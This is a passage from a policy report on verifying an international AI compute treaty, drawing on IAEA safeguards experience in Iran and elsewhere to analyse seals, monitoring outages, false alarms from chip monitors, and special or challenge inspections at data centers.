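Seals may be harder to defeat at a monitored site than in these laboratory tests. The testers could practice in private, with no guards or cameras, whereas an attacker on site might have one chance in a narrow space. This is a good reason to use cameras alongside seals, but it is less reassuring when the attacker is a government. A state that owns the building can practice for months on copies of the seal, and it may have a better workshop than the testers did.

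The result also depends on how the seal is inspected. An inspector who only checks that a seal is closed will miss a replacement that an inspector with a photograph and a record of the markings might catch. Johnston's team agreed, so the tests are better evidence against careless use of seals than against seals in general.

The IAEA introduced its newest seals after the tests, and it requires a formal vulnerability assessment, by its own staff, outside experts or both, before it authorizes equipment. Cryptography should make an electronic seal's log hard to forge, but it doesn't protect the cabinet's hinges. The failure of electronic designs at Los Alamos also shows that electronics alone don't guarantee security. It seems prudent to design inspections on the assumption that a determined state could defeat some seals.

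### A data center where chips keep failing

At the reference site, seals on the racks would preserve the chip count, and seals on the cable trays would preserve the wiring. The cable tray seals may be more valuable. If the treaty required the site to keep its chips in 100 groups with only slow links between them, inspectors could trace the cables once and then seal the trays so that the operator could not rewire the groups between visits. This would work only if no fast cables ran between the groups, because the operator could reconfigure a network switch to use them without touching a cable.

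Seals can't show what the chips compute, so they wouldn't reveal a banned run on sealed racks.

Fuel in a storage cask can sit untouched for decades, but chips fail and technicians replace them. If 5 percent of the site's chips failed each year, technicians would replace 5,000 a year, or about 96 a week, and would have to open a sealed rack each time. If the failures were spread at random, only about a fifth of the racks would go a year unopened. Technicians would also have to open racks to fix broken fans, cables and power supplies.

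If an inspector spent half an hour witnessing each replacement, checking the new serial number and resealing the rack, the work would take 2,500 hours a year. That is roughly one and a half full-time jobs, or three if inspectors from two countries had to attend. With single-use seals, opening the racks would also require 5,000 new seals a year.

Saving repairs for a monthly visit would reduce travel, but inspectors would still have to open nearly as many racks, because a month's 417 failures would affect about 390 different ones. Until it is repaired, a failed chip might also leave all eight chips in its server idle. About 1.7 percent of the site would be out of use at any time with monthly repairs, compared with 0.4 percent with weekly repairs.

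The alternative is a joint procedure that lets technicians work without an inspector present. The IAEA already allows for seals that an operator may remove after giving notice, if the state and the agency have agreed to this. At a data center, the procedure could work as follows:

1. The operator files a declaration naming the rack and the fault before anyone opens it.
2. A technician opens the rack in view of a camera, and an active seal logs the time.
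3. The technician takes a replacement from a store of chips whose serial numbers inspectors have recorded, and puts the failed chip in a sealed bin.
4. The technician closes the rack, and the seal logs this too.
5. At the next visit, inspectors compare the declarations, logs and footage, and examine the contents of the bin.

The bin guards against false reports that chips are broken. If the 5,000 chips discarded in a year still worked, they could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about six days.

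Inspectors could count all the failed chips in the bin and test a sample for dummies. If the operator had replaced 21 of a month's 417 failed chips with convincing dummies, the IAEA's sampling formula implies that inspectors would have to test about 55 chips to have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one dummy. If the operator had replaced only four, they would have to test about 220. This procedure would save inspectors a lot of time if they only wanted to detect large thefts, but less if they also wanted to detect small ones.

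### How small risks add up

Even a very reliable seal leaves some chance that someone will open it without inspectors ever finding out. Let *p* be that chance for one seal in one month, *N* the number of seals and *M* the number of months. If the risks are independent, then:

chance of at least one undetected opening = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × M)

The table compares a site that has 20 seals, the rough nuclear average, with the reference site and its 3,500.

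| Chance per seal per month | 20 seals, 1 year | 3,500 seals, 1 month | 3,500 seals, 1 year | 3,500 seals, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.4% | 30% | 98.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 3.4% | 34% | 88% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.3% | 4.1% | 19% |

A seal good enough for a typical nuclear site could therefore leave inspectors almost certain to miss an opening somewhere in a large data center. Accidental breaks would also add up. If one seal in 1,000 broke this way each month, the reference site would have 42 broken seals a year, and each would require someone to recheck the rack.

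One undetected opening would rarely be a disaster, though, because a rack holds only 32 chips, which would need about two and a half years to perform 10^24 FLOP. To do it in 29 days, the operator would have to steal about 1,000 chips, which means emptying 32 racks. If inspectors check every seal and have only a 10 percent chance of recognizing each defeated one, the chance that they miss all 32 is 0.9^32, or about 3 percent. Even weak checks would therefore probably expose the theft.

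That calculation assumes that inspectors have an independent chance of detecting tampering at each seal. If the operator has found a tampering method that the inspection can't detect, it will work on the 32nd rack as well as on the first. Using several types of seal and sending a random selection to a laboratory would make such a method harder to rely on.

Inspectors can also stop the risk from accumulating by recounting the chips. A full recount sets a new baseline, so undetected openings from earlier years no longer leave the count in doubt. Chips are much easier to recount than fuel in a closed cask, so a data center treaty could rely less on seals than nuclear safeguards do and use them mainly to protect the count for a few months at a time.

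Seals would work better at a data center that was switched off during a pause. Nobody would need to replace failed chips in a hall without power, so inspectors could seal the doors instead of thousands of racks and leave a camera or laser curtain inside. A meter on the power supply would be a separate check, because anyone using the chips in place would have to turn the electricity back on.

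## What happens when monitoring stops?

A gap can open in the record from seals and cameras when equipment breaks, the link to headquarters fails, the state denies inspectors access to the site or equipment, or a war drives them out. Inspectors then try to recover any data the instruments stored and verify the site again. If they can't fill the gap, they start a new baseline. Their success depends on what kept recording during the gap and whether they can still measure what they were monitoring.

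### Faults and broken links

A failed instrument does little damage if another covers the same item. If two cameras each work 99.9 percent of the time and fail independently, they will be down together for about half a minute a year. State-of-health data may give early warning of a weak battery or a failing disk, so technicians can replace the part in time. If both cameras fail anyway, inspectors have to check the item again, and the new measurement becomes the baseline.

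Planned changes needn't leave a gap in monitoring. In April 2022, Iran asked the IAEA to monitor some sealed machines with cameras at Natanz, one of its main nuclear sites. The IAEA (2022) reported that inspectors finished installing the cameras before they removed the seals.

When only the link to headquarters fails, inspectors can still collect the stored recordings later, so the data is delayed rather than lost. But until someone visits, headquarters can't tell whether a cable was cut or a camera was smashed. Under IAEA practice, instruments that don't regularly send data to headquarters need servicing at least every three months, so the visit can't be put off indefinitely.

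A data center would need much faster warning. If each instrument sent a signed message every minute, the inspectorate would notice that the messages had stopped before the reference site had performed 10^22 FLOP, which takes about four minutes. A second link by a different route would help show whether the fault was in the cable or the instrument.

### Recordings under seal in Iran

Monitoring of Iran's nuclear program has faced both refusal and war. In 2015, Iran agreed with six world powers to limit the program and accept extra monitoring. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018. Iran began dropping its commitments in 2019, saying the deal gave it the right to do so. It ended the extra monitoring on February 23, 2021, under a new law.

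Two days earlier, Iran and the IAEA had agreed on a stopgap, which the agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) describes. The agency's cameras and meters would keep recording, but the recordings would stay in Iran under IAEA seals. If Iran returned to the deal, inspectors could use the recordings to fill the gap in their records. Inspectors would no longer get timely warning of a violation, but at this stage they could still hope to recover all the missing data.

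The arrangement was due to last three months. After that, Iran promised only to keep the recordings for another month. From May 25, inspectors could neither confirm that the equipment was running nor replace its storage media. Iran gave them access to most of the sites on September 20–22, according to EA WorldView, about four weeks after the deadline for servicing the equipment.

The first permanent loss of monitoring data came at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts. An explosion hit the workshop in June 2021, and Iran blamed Israel. Iran removed the IAEA's four cameras and showed them to inspectors in September. One was in pieces, another was badly damaged and two looked intact. Inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras, but the storage medium from the destroyed one was missing. An Iranian official said that the attack had destroyed it too, according to Tasnim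 News Agency's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site*.

Iran kept inspectors out of the workshop, which its envoy said was still under security and judicial investigation. It let them install new cameras in December, after the IAEA agreed to let Iranian security officials examine a sample camera (IAEA, 2021). By then, no IAEA camera had covered the workshop for about six months, and the agency couldn't be certain that the workshop had made nothing in that time.

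The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) concluded that inspectors could no longer fully determine how many rotor tubes and bellows, two important centrifuge parts, Iran had made since February 2021. They could still check whether Iran's figures were consistent with the surviving recordings.

In June 2022, Iran had the IAEA remove all 27 cameras and the two other monitors installed under the 2015 deal. Iran said it was ending voluntary gestures of goodwill. It also called a resolution by the agency's board hasty, unbalanced and based on fake information from Israel, according to Nuclear Engineering International. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reported that around 40 cameras required by Iran's basic safeguards agreement weren't affected.

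The IAEA thought it might still be able to repair the record if the equipment returned within three to four weeks and the old recordings stayed under seal. By September, more than 12 weeks had passed. The agency would now need all of Iran's records for the period and extra inspections to check them, and would have to establish whether the stored recordings were complete and accurate. The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022) called reviewing about a year and a half of video an enormous task. Even if all this went well, the agency expected to have considerable difficulty confirming how many centrifuges Iran had.

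Iran said it would deal with the cameras as part of a revived nuclear deal and wanted the United States to lift sanctions, according to Dawn. The cameras were never reinstalled, and by September 2025 the IAEA (2025) had concluded that it would not be able to restore its knowledge of Iran's centrifuges, heavy water or uranium ore concentrate.

### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure Iran's uranium until June 13, 2025, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The United States later joined the bombing. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

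Inspectors had visited all three of Iran's enrichment plants in the three weeks before the attacks began, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a recent baseline. It estimated that Iran then had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, including 441 kg enriched to as much as 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. The IAEA no longer knows how much of this uranium is left or where it is.

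Inspectors may be able to recover some of that knowledge by finding the uranium and measuring it again. Rauf (2025), who used to head verification and security policy at the IAEA, notes in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that the agency has an accurate count of the tagged cylinders from just before the attacks. He calculates that the most enriched uranium could fit in as few as 16 cylinders, each about a meter long. Inspectors would have to work among rubble, unexploded bombs and hazardous uranium compounds. They might still doubt Iran's figures afterward, because the bombing may have scattered some of the material.

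The IAEA reported that inspectors returned in the fall of 2025 to the Bushehr power plant and to four undamaged facilities in Tehran, but not to the bombed sites. Iran had agreed in Cairo that September on procedures for all its sites. Iran International's *IAEA wants full reengagement with Iran, chief says* (2025) reports that Iran canceled the agreement in November after the agency's board demanded information about the bombed sites.

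The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and the IAEA stopped its inspections for the second time. By early June, inspectors had returned only to Bushehr, and the agency could not verify the status of any other declared site, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The unverified sites now included undamaged plants as well as the bombed ones.

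A senior UN official told the Security Council in July that the UN nuclear agency's continuity of knowledge "could not be restored," according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog has lost all knowledge of Iran's nuclear program* (2026). That is probably true for the period when inspectors were away. They could learn what Iran has now by establishing a new baseline, but they could not learn everything that happened in their absence.

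Iran denies responsibility. Najafi (2026), its ambassador to the IAEA, argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that the attacks had made safe access impossible and that the IAEA itself had withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. Najafi cited rules of treaty law that let a state suspend an obligation when unforeseen events make it impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances. Murphy reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in November that IAEA head Rafael Grossi saw no current technical reason why inspectors couldn't enter the bombed sites.

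The IAEA's latest report, dated November 13, 2026, is confidential, but journalists have seen it. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran said it couldn't discuss new inspections while the US president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. It promised to resume full cooperation when legal and practical conditions allowed. It also raised concerns about confidentiality, since the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program. The IAEA called its own lack of information a proliferation concern. It said it could return at short notice and suggested that Iran consider gradual steps.

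Iran's safety argument is a stronger reason to refuse visits than to withhold paperwork. Iran also owes the agency a written report on the bombed sites and their uranium, which it could send without letting inspectors in. But a report that gave the uranium's location could help an attacker if it leaked, so even sending the report requires Iran to trust the agency.

Inspectors have no earlier record to restore for an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and the bombing began the next day, when inspectors were due to visit. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

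The gap in monitoring North Korea has lasted much longer. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009 and resumed work on enrichment and plutonium within a few years. According to Georgia Tech, outsiders have since had to rely on satellite images, seismic data and airborne traces such as xenon gas. These can reveal a bomb test but can't replace an inventory of nuclear material. A secret training run would produce no seismic signal or airborne trace, so outsiders would have even less evidence of it.

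### One dark day at the reference site

The IAEA didn't explain why it could tolerate a gap of three to four weeks in Iran, but a workshop can make only so many parts in that time. A compute inspectorate could set a similar limit on what an operator might have done unobserved:

most hidden FLOP = number of unmonitored chips × FLOP per second per chip × length of the gap in seconds

If monitoring of the whole reference site fails for one day, the operator could perform up to 3.5×10^24 FLOP unobserved, 3.5 times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The inspectorate should also assume the fastest speed the operator could plausibly reach, because 8-bit arithmetic would raise the one-day total to about 8.6×10^24 FLOP.

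| Length of the gap | One rack (32 chips) | 1,000 chips | Whole reference site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4.6×10^19 | 1.4×10^21 | 1.4×10^23 |
| 1 day | 1.1×10^21 | 3.5×10^22 | 3.5×10^24 |
| 4 weeks | 3.1×10^22 | 9.7×10^23 | 9.7×10^25 |
| 3 months (90 days) | 1.0×10^23 | 3.1×10^24 | 3.1×10^26 |

A four-week gap in monitoring, which the IAEA might have tolerated in Iran, would be far too long for a whole data center but just short enough for a group of 1,000 chips with no fast links to the others. Monitoring failures that affect only a few chips at a time therefore do much less harm than failures of the whole system, so there is good reason to give each group its own sensors, storage and communications link.

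An operator can also spread a banned run over many short outages by saving the half-trained model each time monitoring resumes and continuing during the next outage. Ten outages of 42 minutes each would give the reference site enough time for 10^24 FLOP. The inspectorate would therefore have to keep a running total of outage time for each site.

### What a recount can't restore

After an outage, inspectors can count the chips again and compare the serial numbers with the register. A complete match restores their knowledge of the hardware. This check works even after a war if a copy of the register is safe abroad, much as the IAEA still has its list of cylinders. However, inspectors would have to search the debris for serial numbers, since an operator could report working chips as burned.

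Inspectors cannot tell what the chips computed by counting them, because a chip that trained a banned model looks the same as one that sat idle. This makes past computation harder to trace than Iran's missing centrifuge parts, which still exist somewhere. Inspectors can lower the upper bound on hidden computation only by finding records that account for some of the chips' time.

Energy totals are the simplest such record. Suppose the reference site draws 140 megawatts when every chip is busy and 50 when all are idle. It would use 3,360 megawatt-hours in a busy day and 1,200 in an idle one. If a sealed meter shows 1,740 for the dark day, the chips did about a quarter of a full day's work. The limit falls from 3.5×10^24 to 8.6×10^23 FLOP, below the draft's ceiling. Inspectors would need to add a margin, because chips can do more work per unit of energy at lower speeds. The meter also helps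 only if the site was fairly quiet. A site that answered prompts all day would use about as much energy as one that was training, so the limit would barely move.

Sealed local logs could lower the limit further, because they show what the chips were doing. If Cankaya's network taps lose their link but keep storing hashes, the inspectorate can collect the hashes later and test a random sample in the usual way. If the records convincingly account for 90 percent of the dark day's chip-hours, at most 3.5×10^23 FLOP remain unexplained. Shavit's weight snapshots would also help if the chips' software kept running. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, about a tenth of the chips would take one during the dark day. A random sample of 30 chips would then have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of these chips, and its snapshot would show any job that used the whole site.

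If a state withdraws its consent, an arrangement like Iran's in 2021 would be better than switching the instruments off. The instruments would keep recording, and the state would hold the data under seal until the dispute ended. But the state could lose or destroy the only copy, as Karaj showed. A second, encrypted copy in a neutral country would reduce that risk, provided the state couldn't block its transmission and neither side could open it alone.

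### Rules for an outage

A treaty should specify what an operator must do when monitoring stops, because seven hours is little time to negotiate. The table compares four possible rules for a day-long outage of the whole reference site.

| Rule | Most the site could compute unobserved | Cost to an honest operator |
|---|---|---|
| Presume innocence | 3.5×10^24 FLOP | None |
| Send inspectors, who arrive after 12 hours | 1.7×10^24 FLOP before they arrive | Staff time and some disruption |
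| Cut computing to 10 percent | 3.5×10^23 FLOP | 2.2 million chip-hours |
| Power down until re-verification | None | 2.4 million chip-hours, and as many again for each day of re-verification |

Presuming the operator innocent is reasonable when a few sensors fail briefly, but doing so after every outage would reward operators for unreliable equipment. Extra visits cost little and would reveal missing chips, but they could come too late to interrupt a seven-hour run.

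Powering down gives the most protection but could be ruinous if the equipment were unreliable. Suppose faults cause ten outages a year, lasting nine hours in total. If inspectors examined a sample of 300 chips after each outage and needed a day to do it, the operator would lose about ten days of work, or 3 percent of the year. If they recounted every chip and needed two weeks each time, the site would be off for 140 days. The rule would also give a rival a reason to cut the cables and could interrupt services that hospitals or banks depend on.

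If the site were automatically cut to 10 percent of its computing, the same operator would lose only about eight hours of full output a year. For a site that mainly runs inference, it would be less disruptive to disable the fast links between groups of 1,000 chips and let each group continue. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then take weeks, and most users would notice little. An operator with an approved training run on more than 1,000 chips would have to pause it.

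If a treaty requires a data center to cut computing or power during a monitoring outage, the inspectorate can't confirm the cut with the instruments that have failed. It would need at least one independent device, such as a meter on the main supply with its own battery and communications link. A state that had expelled the inspectors could ignore the rule, but its refusal would itself be a violation, so other governments could respond without first proving what the chips had computed.

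The response to a monitoring outage should depend on how many chips are unmonitored and for how long, regardless of who caused it. Iran and its critics have argued for more than a year about who is to blame for the IAEA's loss of knowledge about Iran's nuclear program, while the gap in that knowledge has grown. The parties to a compute treaty could discuss who was at fault in later consultations while the site runs at reduced power.

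War is harder to plan for. On the first day of the 2025 attacks, Iran told the IAEA that it would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The IAEA replied that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material. A state that expected its data centers to be bombed might similarly move its chips and refuse to say where, even if it did not intend to train a banned model. A compute treaty could require states to declare such moves, but a government under attack would probably comply only if it trusted the inspectorate to keep the new location secret.

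## How is an alarm checked and settled?

Monitoring can cause disputes even when it works, because instruments sometimes raise false alarms, which go off when nobody has broken the rules. The opposite error is a missed detection, a violation that sets off no alarm. An inspectorate has to decide how much of each error it can tolerate, and then find out which alarms are real.

### The trade-off between the two errors

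The balance between false alarms and missed violations depends on the score at which a monitor raises an alarm. In Kimpson's test of one chip's electric current, a high score meant unfamiliar work. Permitted work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. Kimpson's threshold was 0.629. A threshold above 0.68 would have flagged no permitted work but missed some training, and one much lower than 0.629 would have flagged more permitted work without catching any more training.

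The trade-off shows more starkly in software that Gargiulo and Kulp published in two versions, one of which had also learned from examples of disguised training. Kimpson tried both on three recordings in which a chip trained a model and ran inference side by side. The version with those examples detected the training in all three recordings, but it also labeled all the permitted reading of prompts as training. The other version mislabeled only 2.4 percent of the prompt reading but completely missed the training in one recording.

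The IAEA generally sets the probability of a false alarm in its nuclear accounting tests at around 1 percent. That is manageable for a test that inspectors carry out a few times a year. But a monitor like Kimpson's scores every chip once a second, so a 1 percent error rate would produce 1,000 suspicious scores a second at the reference site.

### Eleven thousand alarms an hour

Kimpson's monitor ignored isolated suspicious scores and raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If every chip at the reference site had the same rate:

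100,000 chips ÷ 8.8 hours per alarm = about 11,000 false alarms an hour

The site would have roughly 100 million false alarms a year. If each took an inspector ten minutes to check, about 1,900 inspectors would have to be working at all times. If the operator trained a banned model on 1,000 chips and each chip raised one alarm, only about one in 100,000 of that year's alarms would be real. Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare, which statisticians call the base-rate problem.

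The figure of 11,000 is very uncertain because it rests on a single alarm. If false alarms happen at random, one in 8.8 hours is compatible with a true rate between one every two weeks and one every 95 minutes. For the reference site, that means between 290 and 63,000 false alarms an hour. The rate could be even higher at a busy site, since Kimpson's chip was mostly idle.

### How to reduce the load

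A large training run uses many chips at once, whereas random false alarms are scattered. Suppose the inspectorate divides the site into groups of 1,000 chips and responds only when at least 20 chips in a group are in alarm in the same minute. At Kimpson's observed rate, a group would have about two false alarms in a typical minute and would almost never reach 20 by chance. Even at the top of the range, a threshold of 40 would produce less than one false group alarm a year across the whole site.

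An operator could stay below the threshold of 20 by training on 16 chips, but those chips would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If the operator combined 16 chips from each of the 100 groups, a count across the whole site would expose the run, because it would add 1,600 alarms to the usual 200 or so.

This calculation assumes that chips raise false alarms independently, which Kimpson could not test with one chip. At a real site, many chips would often raise false alarms together. When an operator installs a new model, thousands of chips may begin unfamiliar work in the same minute, and the alarms could look just like those from a banned run. Operators would therefore need to declare such changes in advance, so that inspectors could update the reference recording.

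Averaging readings over a longer window also helps. If the errors in successive readings are independent, averaging *n* readings reduces the random error by a factor of √n. An hour contains 720 five-second readings, so an hourly average would have about one twenty-seventh of the random error of a single reading. But averaging dilutes short bursts of training, and it doesn't remove errors that last all day. For example, Kimpson's monitor flagged 0.1 percent of idle time on one day and 9 percent on the next.

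Waiting gives the violator time to compute, as the table shows.

| Delay before the alarm | Share of a 10^24 FLOP run completed by the whole site | Share completed by 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1 minute | 0.24% | 0.002% |
| 10 minutes | 2.4% | 0.02% |
| 1 hour | 14% | 0.14% |
| 1 day | 346% | 3.5% |

A one-minute delay does almost no harm. A one-day delay is acceptable for 1,000 chips but too long for a run that uses the whole site, so the inspectorate could set short windows for site-wide alarms and longer ones for alarms involving small groups of chips.

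It could also use staged thresholds, with a sensitive first test and stricter tests for the cases it flags. If a second test cleared 99.9 percent of 11,000 false alarms an hour, 11 would remain. If a rerun of the recorded work then cleared 99 percent of those, inspectors would handle about one alarm every nine hours. Staging also misses more violations, because each stage can wrongly clear a real one. Three independent stages that detect 99, 95 and 95 percent of violations together detect only 89 percent.

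Kimpson also tested software that looked specifically for training and might serve as the second stage. It raised no alarms during 57 minutes of undeclared computing unrelated to AI, while the main monitor was in alarm for almost all of that time. But in one run that disguised training by varying its timing, the software flagged only 76 percent of the windows.

### The ladder of response

An alarm that survives these tests needs an explanation. A treaty could set out the following steps, with time limits for negotiators to choose.

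| Step | What happens | Possible time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic recheck | Software checks the sensor and nearby chips, and reruns a sample of recorded work | Minutes |
| Question to the operator | The operator identifies the job and supplies its records | Hours |
| Technical visit | Inspectors examine the sensor, the racks and the logs | One day |
| Consultation between governments | Officials seek an explanation or agree on further access | Several days |
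| Special or challenge inspection | Inspectors go beyond their routine access | Several days |
| Referral to a political body | Governments decide whether the state has broken the treaty and how to respond | Weeks or longer |

Most alarms should end at the first or second step. The IAEA likewise first considers innocent causes, such as a mistake in the operator's records. But it lists denial of access as a possible anomaly, so a state can't end an inquiry by refusing access.

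The IAEA's additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, offers a model for technical visits. Inspectors must normally give 24 hours' written notice, with reasons. If they are already inspecting a site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. The state may request managed access, which protects commercial or security secrets but must still let inspectors resolve the question that prompted the visit.

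Since a run can finish within hours, the inspectorate might need the power to disable the affected chips' fast links until the alarm is settled, as it might during a monitoring outage. An honest operator would probably accept this a few times a year, but not every nine hours.

### Special inspections and challenge inspections

If ordinary access doesn't settle a question, the IAEA can seek a special inspection. The standard safeguards agreement allows this when the agency considers a state's information, including its explanations, inadequate. The agency and the state must first consult, and if the state agrees, inspectors may visit additional places or see more information.

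If the state refuses access, the IAEA's board can declare that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to provide it without delay, even while a formal dispute is under way. If the agency still can't verify that the state has diverted no nuclear material, the board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, and may then report the matter to the UN Security Council.

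The board can act without definitive proof that the state is making a bomb. Carlson (2022) explains in *IAEA safeguards* that the negotiators wanted this because such proof might be unattainable. He adds that international fact-finding usually means judging which explanation is more probable. A compute treaty would need a similar rule, since inspectors may never be able to prove what a chip calculated.

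Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state has to request a challenge inspection, because the inspectorate can't start one itself. The accused state has no right to refuse the inspection.

| | IAEA special inspection | Chemical Weapons Convention challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The agency | Any member state |
| Earlier consultation | Required, "forthwith" | Optional; the accused state must answer a request for clarification within 10 days |
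| Who can block it | The state can withhold agreement, and the board can then press it | The executive council, by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours |
| Notice | No fixed period | At least 12 hours before inspectors arrive in the country |
| Deadline for entry to the site | None | 108 hours after arrival |
| Length of inspection | No fixed limit | 84 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it |

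Governments and inspectorates have rarely used special or challenge inspections. Romania invited a special inspection in 1992 to expose work by its former government. North Korea refused one in 1993, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported the country to the Security Council. No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997.

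Inspections that followed the convention's deadlines would also come too late to interrupt most training. Up to five days could pass between notice and entry, long enough for the reference site to complete 17 seven-hour runs. Inspectors waiting at the perimeter can check departing vehicles for chemicals or chips, but they can't see an operator deleting files.

### The particles at Fordow

The IAEA resolved a serious anomaly at Iran's Fordow enrichment plant in 2023 without a special inspection. The underground plant had been enriching uranium to 60 percent since November 2022, using two linked groups of centrifuges.

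IAEA inspectors made an unannounced visit on January 16, 2023. Later that day, Iran changed how the centrifuges were connected without telling the agency. The IAEA reported that inspectors discovered the change on their next unannounced visit, five days later. The agency told Iran it should have declared the change in advance.

On January 22, inspectors took samples at the point where the enriched uranium left the centrifuges. A laboratory found particles enriched to as much as 83.7 percent, not far below the 90 percent usually considered weapons grade. The particles could have come from a brief fluctuation in the process or from a deliberate attempt to enrich uranium to a higher level. The agency asked Iran to explain.

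Iran replied on February 20 that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred when it began 60 percent enrichment in November or when it replaced a feed cylinder. The inspectors could test part of this explanation because a single cylinder had collected the plant's most enriched uranium since November. They sampled it on February 26, and the IAEA reported that the uranium was enriched to no more than 60 percent. Iran had also agreed to more frequent and intensive checks at the plant.

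Between February 22 and March 19, Iranian officials met the inspectors several times and gave them operating data. The IAEA compared the data with its own measurements. In a letter dated March 30, it told Iran that the information was "not inconsistent" with the explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. But it said that only the annual inventory of the plant's nuclear material could confirm that Iran had diverted none. Inspectors carried out the inventory in late April and early May. In September, the IAEA reported that it had accepted the explanation and that initial results showed no sign of diversion.

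The investigation took 67 days from the sample to the letter, and the September report came more than seven months after the sample. The Institute for Science and International Security (2023), an American research group, objected that the agency had given no details of its findings. The agency's finding of "not inconsistent" is also weaker than proof. Still, the agency had tested Iran's account against physical material and independent measurements.

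At a data center, stored traffic and model checkpoints would have to provide the kind of evidence that the cylinder did. If they were preserved, inspectors could test an operator's explanation in much less than 67 days, because they wouldn't have to wait for a uranium laboratory or an annual inventory. Without them, the explanation would be hard to confirm or refute.

### A question that stayed open

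The IAEA had much less success with uranium particles at Varamin and Turquzabad, two sites that Iran had never declared. The IAEA (2023) concluded that Varamin had been a pilot plant for processing uranium between 1999 and 2003. The agency suspected that Iran had used Turquzabad to store equipment from earlier secret work.

In November 2022, the agency's board called on Iran to explain the particles and allow further sampling (IAEA, 2023). Iran promised in March 2023 to resolve the outstanding issues. By September, IAEA head Rafael Grossi saw no progress and was still asking for technically credible explanations, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports No Progress on Iran Probe*. Iran disputed this. On June 12, 2025, the board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities.

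Fordow was probably easier to settle because of the evidence available as well as Iran's willingness to cooperate. It was a working, declared plant where inspectors could sample a cylinder and check an inventory. At the undeclared places, they were trying to reconstruct work that had ended about two decades earlier. Iran held much of what they needed, and more consultation couldn't replace missing records.

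### Should an anomaly trigger an inspection automatically?

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that certain anomalies in computing should trigger a challenge inspection without any state having to accuse another. They argue that states don't request such inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally.

Their 2026 essay draws on a database of 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties, but it doesn't present data on why states hold back. States have never used the procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which fits the essay's explanation. But they could also be holding back because an accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence and will look foolish if inspectors find nothing. An automatic trigger would help with all of these problems.

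The IAEA's experience strengthens the case for a rule that officials can't quietly set aside. The agency can request a special inspection without waiting for one state to accuse another, yet it has rarely done so. Inspectorate officials also have reasons to avoid a confrontation, and such a rule would protect them from pressure.

One objection is that operators would exploit the alarm trigger. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave its calibration to later work, but with any fixed threshold, a violator would know how much it could do without setting off an alarm. An operator could also cause harmless alarms until inspectors stopped taking them seriously, or act right after an inspection, as Iran did at Fordow.

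Making some visits random would make the system harder to game. The inspectorate could visit after every large anomaly and after a random 5 percent of small ones. An operator whose project caused 50 small anomalies would then face a 92 percent chance of at least one visit.

Nuisance visits are a bigger problem. If 100 declared sites each had two false triggers a year, inspectors would make 200 fruitless visits. If the trigger also caught one real violation that year, only one visit in 201 would find anything. The trigger should therefore respond only to alarms that persist after the automatic recheck and that the operator hasn't explained in time, and the first response should be a technical visit. A finding that a state has broken the treaty needs human judgment, and governments are unlikely to accept such a finding from software.

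Visits could also expose secrets. A rival able to tamper with a sensor might set off an alarm to get inspectors into the data center. Managed access would limit what the inspectors saw, especially if they examined only the affected racks and any jobs were rerun on isolated computers inside the site.

News of an alarm can do damage too. Journalists had reported the Fordow particles before the IAEA confirmed them in a report on February 28, 2023, according to FDD's *Iran Enriched Uranium to Near Atomic-Weapons Grade, IAEA Confirms* (2023). The agency was still weighing Iran's explanation. A compute inspectorate could handle the first steps privately with the operator and inform other governments only if a technical visit failed to settle the matter. To show that it wasn't hiding alarms, it could publish the number closed at each step, without naming the sites.

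## What did permanent inspector presence achieve in earlier treaties?

An inspector who lived beside a data center could look into an alarm within minutes, while the job that caused it was still running. Two earlier treaties kept inspectors at foreign sites day and night for years. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors watched states destroy their stockpiles. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors each watched the gates of a factory in the other's country.

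### Watching chemical weapons disappear

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has carried out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. The Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, prescribes different methods for weapons in storage and weapons being destroyed at a plant.

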